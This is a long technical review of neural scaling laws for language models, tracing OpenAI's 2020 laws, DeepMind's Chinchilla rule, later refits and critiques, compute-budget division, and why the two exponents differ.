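Leaving the constant out makes the exponent too small. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with and without a constant. Leaving it out cut the exponent by nearly half and made the squared error almost ten times larger. They expect the exponent of 0.070 to be too small for the same reason.

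Their refit of the data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study gives an idea of the size of the effect. It has a size exponent of 0.35 and a constant of 1.82 nats, so the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is $0.35 \times (L-1.82)/L$. For a model with about 360 million parameters and unlimited data, $L$ is 2.33 and the slope is 0.076, the same as OpenAI's exponent. The two match only at that size. At 10 million parameters the formula gives a slope of 0.17, while OpenAI's line stayed straight. The missing constant can explain much of the gap between the two exponents, but not why OpenAI's line stayed straight.

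### The formula in use now

The standard equation today is the one from the Chinchilla study:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This equation is the 2019 sum with different letters and without the outer function for random guessing. *Ambiguous Fits* describes the Chinchilla approach as still widely used in October 2026. To fit the five parameters, researchers run an optimiser from 4,500 starting points and keep the best result. Barkeshli and colleagues note that other researchers did not adopt OpenAI's $L(N,D)$. They also question its third principle, since theory predicts fractional powers of $D$ in some situations. When they fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponents averaged 0.41, well below the 1 that OpenAI's equation implies for a fixed model. The test is imperfect because OpenAI trained on repeated text and stopped its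 runs early, whereas the Chinchilla models were still learning from fresh text.

The main complaint in 2026 is that the sum treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with 404 published training runs. In a sum, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. In the measurements, larger models gained slightly more from it. The Chinchilla equation was accurate in the middle of the range but wrong by several per cent for the most unbalanced combinations, such as a small model trained on a great deal of text. Their replacement is

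$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

The general formula reduces to the Chinchilla equation when $k = 1$, and to OpenAI's when $E = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned the general formula without $E$ in a 2020 footnote, but did not use it because it needed one more parameter and broke their third principle.

On the 404 runs, the new formula cut the average error for larger models from 1.5% to 0.5%. For models well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, it cut the error from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own runs but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the published ones. Those two tests used three and seven models, so the formula's advantage that far beyond the fitted range is uncertain.

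Other groups have found similar faults. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the plain sum fits poorly at extreme sizes and that Meta's formula gives better predictions for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), the sum's typical error is more than four times that of a formula based on overtraining (training a model on more text than is usual for its size). A formula with a different interaction between size and data did no better than the sum, so not every interaction helps. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla equation describes a full set of runs well, but its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target grows.

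Bryant and Liu object that the equation predicts infinite loss with no data, can't represent overfitting, and doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. Rosenfeld and colleagues had addressed the first problem in 2019. Bryant and Liu's own formula caps the loss at the level of guessing and includes a term for overfitting. It has eight free parameters instead of five, and it predicted unseen runs best in 16 of 18 tests.

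Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing such formulas for this purpose with a small neural network that learns the loss surface, which nearly halved the squared error on held-out Chinchilla runs. But a network has no exponents or constant to interpret. The constant is hard to interpret anyway, because its value depends on the formula. For models trained on computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds a substantial irreducible loss with the Chinchilla equation and almost none with a rival formula called Farseer.

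## How the 2020 paper divided a compute budget

A laboratory planning a training run usually knows first how many chips it can use and for how long. Training a model with $N$ parameters for one pass through $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so a model twice as large can process only half as many tokens with the same compute. The earlier learning curves don't show whether a larger model or more tokens would give the lower loss on a fixed budget. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu let compute grow with each larger dataset, and Rosenfeld and colleagues mapped error against model size and dataset size without fixing compute.

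Kaplan and colleagues fixed the compute budget and looked for the model that performed best within it. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model and little of it into more text. That advice influenced the largest language models of the next two years, until DeepMind found that those models were far too large for the compute used to train them.

### A forerunner in 2019

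Komatsuzaki had asked nearly the same question seven months earlier. Developers at the time often trained language models on the same text dozens of times, and Komatsuzaki estimated that GPT-2 had processed at least 106 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Komatsuzaki proposed using fresh text at every training step, then adjusting the model size and the number of steps while keeping their product, and therefore the compute used, constant.

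The experiment compared Transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters on the Billion Word corpus. Komatsuzaki shifted their training curves to account for the compute used per step and noted where they crossed. The smallest model was best for budgets up to the compute of 12,000 steps of the middle model, and the largest was best from 84,000 steps. The ranges in which each model was best overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, so Komatsuzaki chose 5, a value near the middle, as a rule of thumb. Resizing models by this rule made training up to 2.7 times faster.

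Komatsuzaki assumed that the best ratio of model size to data is the same at every scale, and concluded that both should grow as the square root of compute. The crossing points fit this conclusion. From the first to the second, the budget grows sevenfold and the best model size about 2.7-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.50. Two points are weak evidence, but DeepMind reported the same exponent in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues saw "some parallels" with Komatsuzaki's work, though their own exponent was 0.73.

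### Converting runs to a common batch size

Most of OpenAI's runs used batches of 524,288 tokens, a poor size for some of them. Well below the critical batch size, $B_{\text{crit}}$, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed, so total compute hardly changes. McCandlish and colleagues had found that training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum compute.

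Their result lets researchers convert a run at one batch size, $B$, into two standard quantities:

$$S_{\min} = \frac{S}{1 + B_{\text{crit}}/B} \qquad C_{\min} = \frac{C}{1 + B/B_{\text{crit}}}$$

$S_{\min}$ is the number of steps the same model would need to reach the same loss with very large batches, and $C_{\min}$ is the compute it would need to reach that loss with very small batches.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the loss and not directly on model size. It is about $2 \times 10^8 / L^{4.8}$ tokens, where $L$ is the loss in nats, and it doubles whenever the loss falls by 13%. At a loss of 3 nats, it is about 1.1 million tokens, twice OpenAI's usual batch, so a run that reached 3 nats at the usual batch size could have done so in a third of the steps or with two thirds of the compute. At 6 nats, the critical batch size is only about 39,000 tokens,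 and the minimum compute, $C_{\min}$, is 7% of the compute actually used.

The correction therefore moves the runs that used the least compute furthest to the left on the compute plot. This makes the fitted line shallower, which is why the compute exponent drops from 0.057 to 0.050. OpenAI couldn't have trained at the critical batch size from the start, because that batch size depends on the run's target loss.

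### The equation for size and training steps

To divide a budget, Kaplan and colleagues needed an equation for models that stop training early. They fitted one to their training curves, leaving out the first steps of each run, in which the learning rate was still rising:

$$L(N, S_{\min}) = \left(\frac{6.5 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2{,}100}{S_{\min}}\right)^{0.76}$$

In the derivation below, $N_c$ and $S_c$ are the two large constants, and $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_S$ are the exponents. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever on unlimited data. The second is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps. Dataset size doesn't appear because the equation assumes unlimited data.

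For a model with a billion parameters, the model-size term is 2.35 nats. The training-steps term is 0.30 nats after 10,000 minimum steps and 0.05 after 100,000. By then, further training can reduce the loss only slightly, and only a larger model can reduce the rest. Most of the 2020 rule follows from the exponent for steps being much larger than the exponent for size. Kaplan and colleagues called the fits imperfect but compelling for such a simple equation.

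### Minimising the loss for a fixed budget

The minimum compute for a run is $C_{\min} = 6NB_{\text{crit}}S_{\min}$. Solving this for the number of steps and putting the result into the equation leaves the loss as a function of model size and budget:

$$L = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} + \left(\frac{6NB_{\text{crit}}S_c}{C_{\min}}\right)^{\alpha_S}$$

Now $N$ pulls in both directions. Making the model 1% larger lowers the first term by 0.077%, but it also leaves 1% fewer steps, which raises the second term by 0.76%. The best size is the one at which the gain and the loss cancel:

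$$\alpha_N \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} = \alpha_S \left(\frac{S_c}{S_{\min}}\right)^{\alpha_S}$$

(The critical batch size changes with the loss, but this doesn't affect the result because a small change in $N$ leaves the loss unchanged at the minimum.) The second term must therefore be $0.077/0.76$, or about 10%, of the first, so training should stop when the loss is about 10% above the value the model would eventually reach.

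The billion-parameter model would therefore stop at about 2.58 nats, after roughly 14,000 minimum steps. Training it to within 2% of its final loss, which Kaplan and colleagues took as typical practice, would take about 118,000. They calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped 10% above its final loss instead of 2%, reaches the same loss with 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

The growth rates follow from the same condition. Both terms stay in fixed proportion to the total loss, so lowering the loss by 1% requires a model about 14% larger, 1.3% more steps and, because the critical batch size rises too, batches 5% larger. Most of the additional compute goes into the model because its exponent is so small. In symbols,

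$$N \propto C_{\min}^{\,\alpha_C/\alpha_N} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \frac{1}{\alpha_C} = \frac{1}{\alpha_N} + \frac{1}{\alpha_B} + \frac{1}{\alpha_S}$$

and $\alpha_B = 0.21$ describes the critical batch size. The rounded exponents give $N \propto C_{\min}^{0.68}$. Kaplan and colleagues state the prediction as 0.71. They also measured the exponent by finding the best model for each budget directly from their runs, and got 0.73, which is the number in their rule.

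| Quantity | Exponent from the derivation | Measured exponent | Growth for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.73 | × 5.4 |
| Batch size | 0.25 | 0.24 | × 1.7 |
| Steps | 0.07 | 0.03 | × 1.07 |
| Data processed (batch size × steps) | 0.32 | 0.27 | × 1.9 |

The agreement between the two columns of exponents supports the algebra more than the rule for dividing compute, because both columns come from the same training runs. A flaw in how OpenAI trained its models would affect both.

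With ten times the compute, a laboratory following the rule would train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. With a billion times the compute, the model would be about 3.7 million times larger and the text only 270 times longer. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". Nearly all the extra text would go into larger batches, which many chips can process in parallel, so training would take hardly any more steps. This suited a laboratory that could buy more chips but didn't want to wait longer for results.

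The model also doesn't have to be exactly the best size. Under the equations in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The paper notes that a model at the smaller end of this range takes less compute to run after training, a consideration that later outweighed the rule itself.

### A contradiction between two of the laws

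Kaplan and colleagues found that their equations could not all hold indefinitely. If the amount of training text grows only as $C_{\min}^{0.27}$, the loss predicted by the compute law, $L(C_{\min})$, must eventually fall below the lowest loss that the data law, $L(D)$, allows for that much text. The table shows the calculation, using the published fits.

| Budget, $C_{\min}$ | Text under the 2020 rule | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss by the data law |
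|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PF-day | 20 billion tokens | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 10,000 PF-days | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 PF-days | 450 billion | 1.49 | 1.58 |

The two predictions meet near $10^4$ PF-days and contradict each other in the last row. Kaplan and colleagues put the meeting point at about $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. Their paper gives two figures for the amount of text for one PF-day, 20 billion tokens and 40 billion. Using the second figure, with the exponent of 0.26 printed beside it, moves the meeting point to about $10^5$ PF-days, a tenfold change.

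Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the laws must break down at or before this point. They also conjectured, more boldly, that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible error, and the loss would level off at or before that point.

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict for images and were unsure how to resolve it. They suggested that the compute curve might bend to follow the data curve, which would change the best balance between model size and data and might make it depend on overfitting. This was a good guess about the direction of the change. If data had to grow as $N^{0.74}$, as OpenAI's overfitting rule requires, the compute for one pass through it would grow as $N^{1.74}$, and model size would grow as $C^{0.57}$. That exponent is much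 closer to the one DeepMind later measured than to 0.73.

Training runs passed $10^4$ PF-days in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 29,000 PF-days. PaLM was not a direct test of the conjecture, because it was trained on nearly three times as much text as the rule would have prescribed. The contradiction depends on data growing slowly, and the largest training runs no longer met that condition.

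### GPT-3 and the models that followed

All ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which came out four months later. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) say that because of the scaling analysis they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their example is a GPT-3 model with about 3 billion parameters, which took roughly 50 PF-days of compute to train, about as much as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters.

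GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took 3,640 PF-days to train. For that budget, the 2020 rule gives about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens. OpenAI trained a smaller model on 300 billion tokens, following the general advice but not the exact formula. By the 2020 equations, this departure required only a little more than 20% extra compute.

Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, and the loss followed the compute trend for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. This was an impressive forecast, but the experiment didn't test how to divide a compute budget. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so nobody could tell from the results whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better than the largest one.

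Other laboratories used similar amounts of text. Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were both trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on only 270 billion. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) assumes 450 billion tokens in a planning example for a trillion-parameter model. For a model of that size, the 2020 rule gives about 230 billion tokens, while DeepMind's estimate a year later was 21.2 trillion.

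### DeepMind's three methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best division of a compute budget.

The first method resembles OpenAI's use of the lower edge of its loss curves. It used four training runs of different lengths for each model size, with the longest 16 times the shortest, and found the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The important change from OpenAI's method was that each run lowered its learning rate on a schedule matched to its length.

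For the second method, they chose nine budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. They trained models of many sizes at each budget, giving smaller models more text so that every run used the whole budget. Plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small, and those to the right were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve and tracked how its lowest point moved as the budget grew. This method is known as IsoFLOP, for "equal operations", and it doesn't require an equation for the loss.

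The third method does use one, the sum $E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$. Minimising it for a fixed $6ND$ works much as in OpenAI's derivation and gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss across training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IsoFLOP valleys | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted equation | 0.46 | 0.54 |
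| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of $\alpha = 0.34$ for model size and $\beta = 0.28$ for data. Because the two are close, extra compute should be split roughly evenly between size and data. In OpenAI's equation, the exponent for training steps was ten times the exponent for size, so the benefit of further training seemed to shrink quickly. Hoffmann's group attributed the difference mainly to two of OpenAI's choices: using one learning-rate schedule for all runs and training mostly small models.

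Their three methods give different answers. For Gopher's budget, the first gives 67 billion parameters and the third only 40 billion. The third method's stated range for its exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, is also far too narrow to include either of the other estimates. All three exponents are still far below 0.73, and IsoFLOP experiments on two other datasets gave 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code.

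### Testing the rules against each other

The OpenAI and DeepMind rules give almost the same model size at around 1.4 PF-days, close to that of the largest models in OpenAI's study. Above that budget, the sizes diverge quickly. In the table, OpenAI's figures and DeepMind's for the second and third budgets are calculated from the published fits.

| Budget | OpenAI's 2020 rule | DeepMind's first method | What the laboratories trained |
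|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 PF-days | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1 billion, 20 billion | – |
| 12 PF-days | 4.7 billion, 36 billion | 2.9 billion, 58 billion | Both, as a test |
| 3,640 PF-days | 310 billion, 170 billion | 50 billion, 1.1 trillion | GPT-3: 175 billion, 300 billion |
| 6,700 PF-days | 490 billion, 200 billion | 67 billion, 1.5 trillion | Gopher: 280 billion, 300 billion; Chinchilla: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion |

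The cleanest test used 12 PF-days of compute, or $10^{21}$ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to OpenAI's recommendation, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own. Both had the same batch size, learning rates and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

In a famous test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tasks they shared.

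In DeepMind's fitted equation, limited size accounts for about 0.05 nats of Gopher's loss and limited data for about 0.25. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. By this estimate, using a quarter as many parameters raised the loss by 0.03 nats, and training on more text lowered it by 0.09.

Chinchilla had other advantages over Gopher, however. It used a better training algorithm, AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this combination alone improves a model. Chinchilla's larger training set may also have contained more of the text used in some language-modelling tests. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged having only two comparable runs at that scale. The small head-to-head test is therefore better evidence for the rule than Chinchilla, which is better evidence that following the rule helps in practice.

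Later work has mostly supported near-equal scaling of parameters and tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other groups that also found it. One of those groups found that the best ratio depended on the quality of the text, with better text favouring fewer tokens per parameter.

The popular version of the rule, 20 tokens per parameter, is less certain than the exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays constant only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. With both at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 would require $B$ to be 2.85 times $A$. Hoffmann and colleagues published nearly equal values, 411 for $B$ and 406 for $A$. Their third method implies about 60 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute budget, and the figure of 20 comes from their first two methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly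 treats that figure as an empirical calibration.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers of recent models often train them on far more text than either rule recommends. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the training budgets of several open models, and *Apertus* (2025) gives figures for a Swiss one.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,640 PF-days |
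| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6,700 PF-days |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 78,000 PF-days |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 15,000 PF-days |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 4,300 PF-days |

Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters in total but uses only 13 billion for each token. Qwen3-1.7B took more compute to train than GPT-3, although it has about a hundredth of the parameters. Under the 2020 rule, a model with Apertus's compute budget would have had nearly 3 trillion parameters and been trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens.

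Developers depart from the rules because compute-optimal training minimises only the compute used in training. A developer trains a model once, but every answer the model generates uses more compute, in proportion to the model's size. If enough people will use a model, it makes sense to train a small one on far more data than is compute-optimal. DeepMind's equation predicts that Qwen3-1.7B's loss is about 0.1 nats higher than that of the best-sized model for the same training budget, although the equation is unreliable for models this small relative to their training data.

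DeepMind's method has held up better than the ratio it produced. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier et al., 2026) used IsoFLOP curves at five compute budgets to study diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The diffusion type with the lowest loss needed about 14 times as much compute as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. For the same budget, the best diffusion models were about half the size of the best ordinary ones.

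Pretraining on text also has to share the compute budget with later stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute for pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. It counts $8N$ operations for each token generated during reinforcement learning, or $10N$ if a second copy of the model serves as a reference, compared with $6N$ for each token of pretraining text. The 2020 rule and DeepMind's both leave out these later stages, so they apply only to the compute left for pretraining.

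## Counting parameters without embeddings, and the range of scales covered

Under OpenAI's 2020 rule, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while DeepMind's later exponent was about 0.50. Much of the difference comes from how Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI counted parameters. They left out the embedding tables, which are a small part of a large model but most of a small one. This also widened their range of model sizes and helped make their trend lines straight.

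### What the 2020 count leaves out

A Transformer layer has two main parts. Attention relates each token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a network of width $d$, attention uses four matrices of $d \times d$ parameters and the feed-forward part uses two of $d \times 4d$. That makes $12d^2$ per layer, so

$$N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

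$N$ excludes the embedding tables. The token table has a row of $d$ numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, and the much smaller position table has a row for each of 1,024 positions. Both tables grow in proportion to width, while $N$ grows with depth and with the square of width, so the tables' share of all parameters shrinks as models get larger.

| Network | $N$ | Token embeddings | Embeddings as a share of both |
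|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 128 | 0.39 million | 6.4 million | 94% |
| 12 layers, width 768 | 85 million | 39 million | 31% |
| 48 layers, width 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 80 million | 5% |

Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss of networks trained nearly to convergence against parameter counts with and without embeddings. Networks of different depths fell on separate lines when the count included embeddings, so depth seemed to matter a great deal. These lines merged into one when the embeddings were left out. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with an extreme ratio of depth to width, deviated clearly from that line.

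A network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has exactly the same $N$, the parameter count without embeddings, as one with 8 layers and a width of 64. Including the token embeddings brings the totals to 6.8 million and 3.6 million, respectively. If the two networks reach about the same loss, the shallow one then appears to need nearly twice as many parameters. When embeddings are excluded, results for networks of different depths fall close to a single line, which the OpenAI team took as a sign that embedding tables could be smaller without harming performance.

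It makes sense to leave the embedding tables out when predicting loss from model size, but not when estimating compute. OpenAI's networks used the token table twice. At the input, a network only looks up one row, which takes almost no computation. At the output, it multiplies by the whole table to score every possible next token, which takes $2 \times 50{,}257 \times d$ operations. For the 2-layer network, this is 12.9 million operations per token, compared with the 0.8 million included in $2N$. The estimate $C \approx 6NBS$ therefore leaves out about 90% of the small network's arithmetic but only about 5% of the 48-layer network's.

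Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported parameter counts without mentioning whether they excluded embeddings. Excluding them would barely change the counts for their character models, because an embedding table for 98 symbols is tiny. Their word models had a vocabulary of about 10,000. A two-layer LSTM of width $w$ has roughly $16w^2$ parameters in its layers and $10{,}000w$ in its input table, so the table is larger than the layers when the width is below about 625. If Baidu had excluded embeddings, as OpenAI did, the size of its best word models would have grown faster with data than the published exponent of 0.69 implies. That would reduce the difference between Baidu's "super-linear" and OpenAI's "sub-linear" growth of data with model size, at least for words.

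### The range each study covered

| Axis | Baidu, 2017 | OpenAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Text: 400-fold; images: 800-fold | 22 million to 23 billion tokens: about 1,000-fold |
| Model size | Images: 89,000 to 121 million, or 1,400-fold; speech: 95,000 to 156 million, or 1,600-fold | 768 to 1.5 billion: 2 million-fold |
| Model size with embeddings | Word models: range not stated | About 0.4 million to 1.6 billion: 3,800-fold |
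| Compute | Not plotted; about 25,000-fold implied for word models | About 100 million-fold, after the batch-size correction |

OpenAI covered about six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, far more than Baidu. It covered two to three orders of magnitude in data, about the same as Baidu.

Part of the extra range in model size comes from leaving embedding parameters out of the count. A network with 768 parameters could be a single layer of width 8, and its embedding tables would hold another 410,000. If embeddings are included, OpenAI's range is less than three times that of Baidu's image models. Barkeshli and colleagues noticed the same effect in their experiments.

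The compute fit also covers a narrower range than the eight orders of magnitude on the plot, because it excludes the one-layer networks that performed best below about $10^{-5}$ PF-days. OpenAI's largest standard run comes to about 12 PF-days after the batch-size correction, so the fit covers roughly six orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues report that including the one-layer networks changes the fit only marginally.

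Even a range of six orders of magnitude provides much better evidence for a power law than anyone had before. Over that range, a power law with an exponent of 0.05 halves the loss. A logarithmic curve with the same endpoints would be about 6% higher than the power law in the middle, or some 0.2 nats, while repeated runs with different random seeds varied by only about 0.02 nats.

Much of the wide range of model sizes consists of networks whose parameters are mostly embeddings. These networks are unlike the ones whose performance OpenAI wanted to forecast, so the range is weaker evidence that the exponents will hold for larger models.

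### Whether design changes the slope

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design lowers the learning curve but doesn't make it steeper. Going from two LSTM layers to four made word models about 1.5% worse but didn't change the slope. The two speech recognisers also had almost the same slope, despite their different internal structures. If this were true in general, researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the winner to stay ahead on large ones, because curves with equal slopes never cross on logarithmic axes. The Baidu team recommended this, provided that the small dataset is big enough for the power law to have begun.

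To test how much a Transformer's shape matters when its size is fixed, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI varied the depth, the number of attention heads and the width of the feed-forward part, adjusting the overall width where needed to keep $N$ the same. The loss changed by only a few per cent. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

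Under OpenAI's fits, lowering the loss by 3% takes nearly 50% more parameters or about 80% more compute. Model shape affects the loss much less than a thousandfold change in size does, but a 3% difference would still matter to a developer about to pay for a large training run.

The type of network mattered more. OpenAI's LSTMs, trained on the same text, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of equal size but fell behind on later ones. Recurrent Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, did slightly better than standard Transformers with the same number of parameters but slightly worse than those using the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues published no exponent for LSTMs or recurrent Transformers, so we can't tell from these tests whether the slopes differ.

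Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the slope directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and plotted the remaining loss against compute. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5 nats. If the slopes had been equal, the two ratios would have been the same.

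Smaller changes did behave as Baidu had claimed. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four post-2017 improvements in a modern Transformer, the curve moved but its slope hardly changed. Nor did the slope clearly differ between the training algorithms Adam and stochastic gradient descent, which Baidu had also compared.

Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, compared Transformers with RWKV, a newer recurrent design, at four compute budgets, all below 0.12 PF-days. RWKV's loss was 0.15 to 0.17 nats higher at every budget. They also tested a "spiking" version of RWKV, in which the network's internal signals are on-off pulses, which can save energy on special chips. The extra loss from spiking fell from 0.34 to 0.23 nats as compute grew 33-fold. If loss follows a plain power law between the smallest and largest budgets, the compute exponents are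 0.051 for Transformers, 0.049 for RWKV and 0.054 for spiking RWKV.

Training data can change the slope too, as Baidu suspected. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on artificial text of varying complexity. The exponent for model size was about 0.5 on text generated by a small Transformer and 0.98 on text in which each token depended only on the one before it. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout.

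Baidu's claim holds fairly well for changes within a family of networks, but the evidence is against it for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. That evidence is indirect, because Gundlach and colleagues measured slopes against compute and Baidu measured them against data. Baidu's language experiments differ from OpenAI's by this same move, so the type of network may account for part of the difference between Baidu's data exponent of 0.066 for words and OpenAI's 0.095.

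### An explanation from the published equations

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, asked whether DeepMind's results would have looked like OpenAI's if DeepMind had counted parameters as OpenAI did and used equally small models. They could work out most of this from published numbers.

They needed a formula linking the two counts. If depth grows in proportion to width, $N$ grows as the cube of width, while the embedding tables grow only in proportion to width. The tables are therefore proportional to the cube root of $N$. Fitting this to the models in DeepMind's study gave

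$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491 \times N^{1/3}$$

where $N$ is OpenAI's count. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each. For a model as large as GPT-3, the second part is well under 1% of the total.

Pearce and Song put this formula into DeepMind's loss equation and found the best model size for each compute budget, leaving embeddings out of both size and compute. The best size no longer follows a power law in compute. With the constants from Epoch AI's reanalysis of DeepMind's data, the local exponent is 0.76 for the smallest models, rises to about 0.98 near 2 million parameters, then falls to 0.85 at 10 million, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at a billion. It settles at 0.51 only for much larger models.

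A researcher who fits a straight line through the lower part of this curve will therefore get too high an exponent. To see how high, Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, close to OpenAI's range, and fitted a line to the best ones. The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones, compared with OpenAI's published 0.73.

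They then trained five very small models, each with between 0.8 million and 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Next they checked Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 explanation, that OpenAI hadn't matched its learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. With embeddings counted, the exponent was 0.49 both for one run per size at a constant, well-chosen learning rate and for six runs per size, each with its own schedule.

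The simulation shows that counting parameters without embeddings is enough to produce a number like OpenAI's, but it can't rule out other causes. It uses DeepMind's equation, which describes DeepMind's training runs, so it leaves out any faults in OpenAI's training. The experiments are a limited check, since the models had a context of only 16 tokens and the largest was hundreds of times smaller than OpenAI's largest.

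### An explanation from 900 training runs

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment at roughly OpenAI's scale in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained Transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They used two collections of web text: OpenWebText2, which resembles OpenAI's, and RefinedWeb, which resembles about half of DeepMind's. Starting from close copies of OpenAI's settings, they corrected possible faults one after another.

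| Settings | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from OpenAI | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Final layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting point is well above 0.73 because it corresponds to OpenAI's raw exponent, 0.88, from before the correction for batch size.

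The final layer scores every possible next token. Leaving it out of the count greatly understated the compute needed to train small models. Counting it lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, the largest single change.

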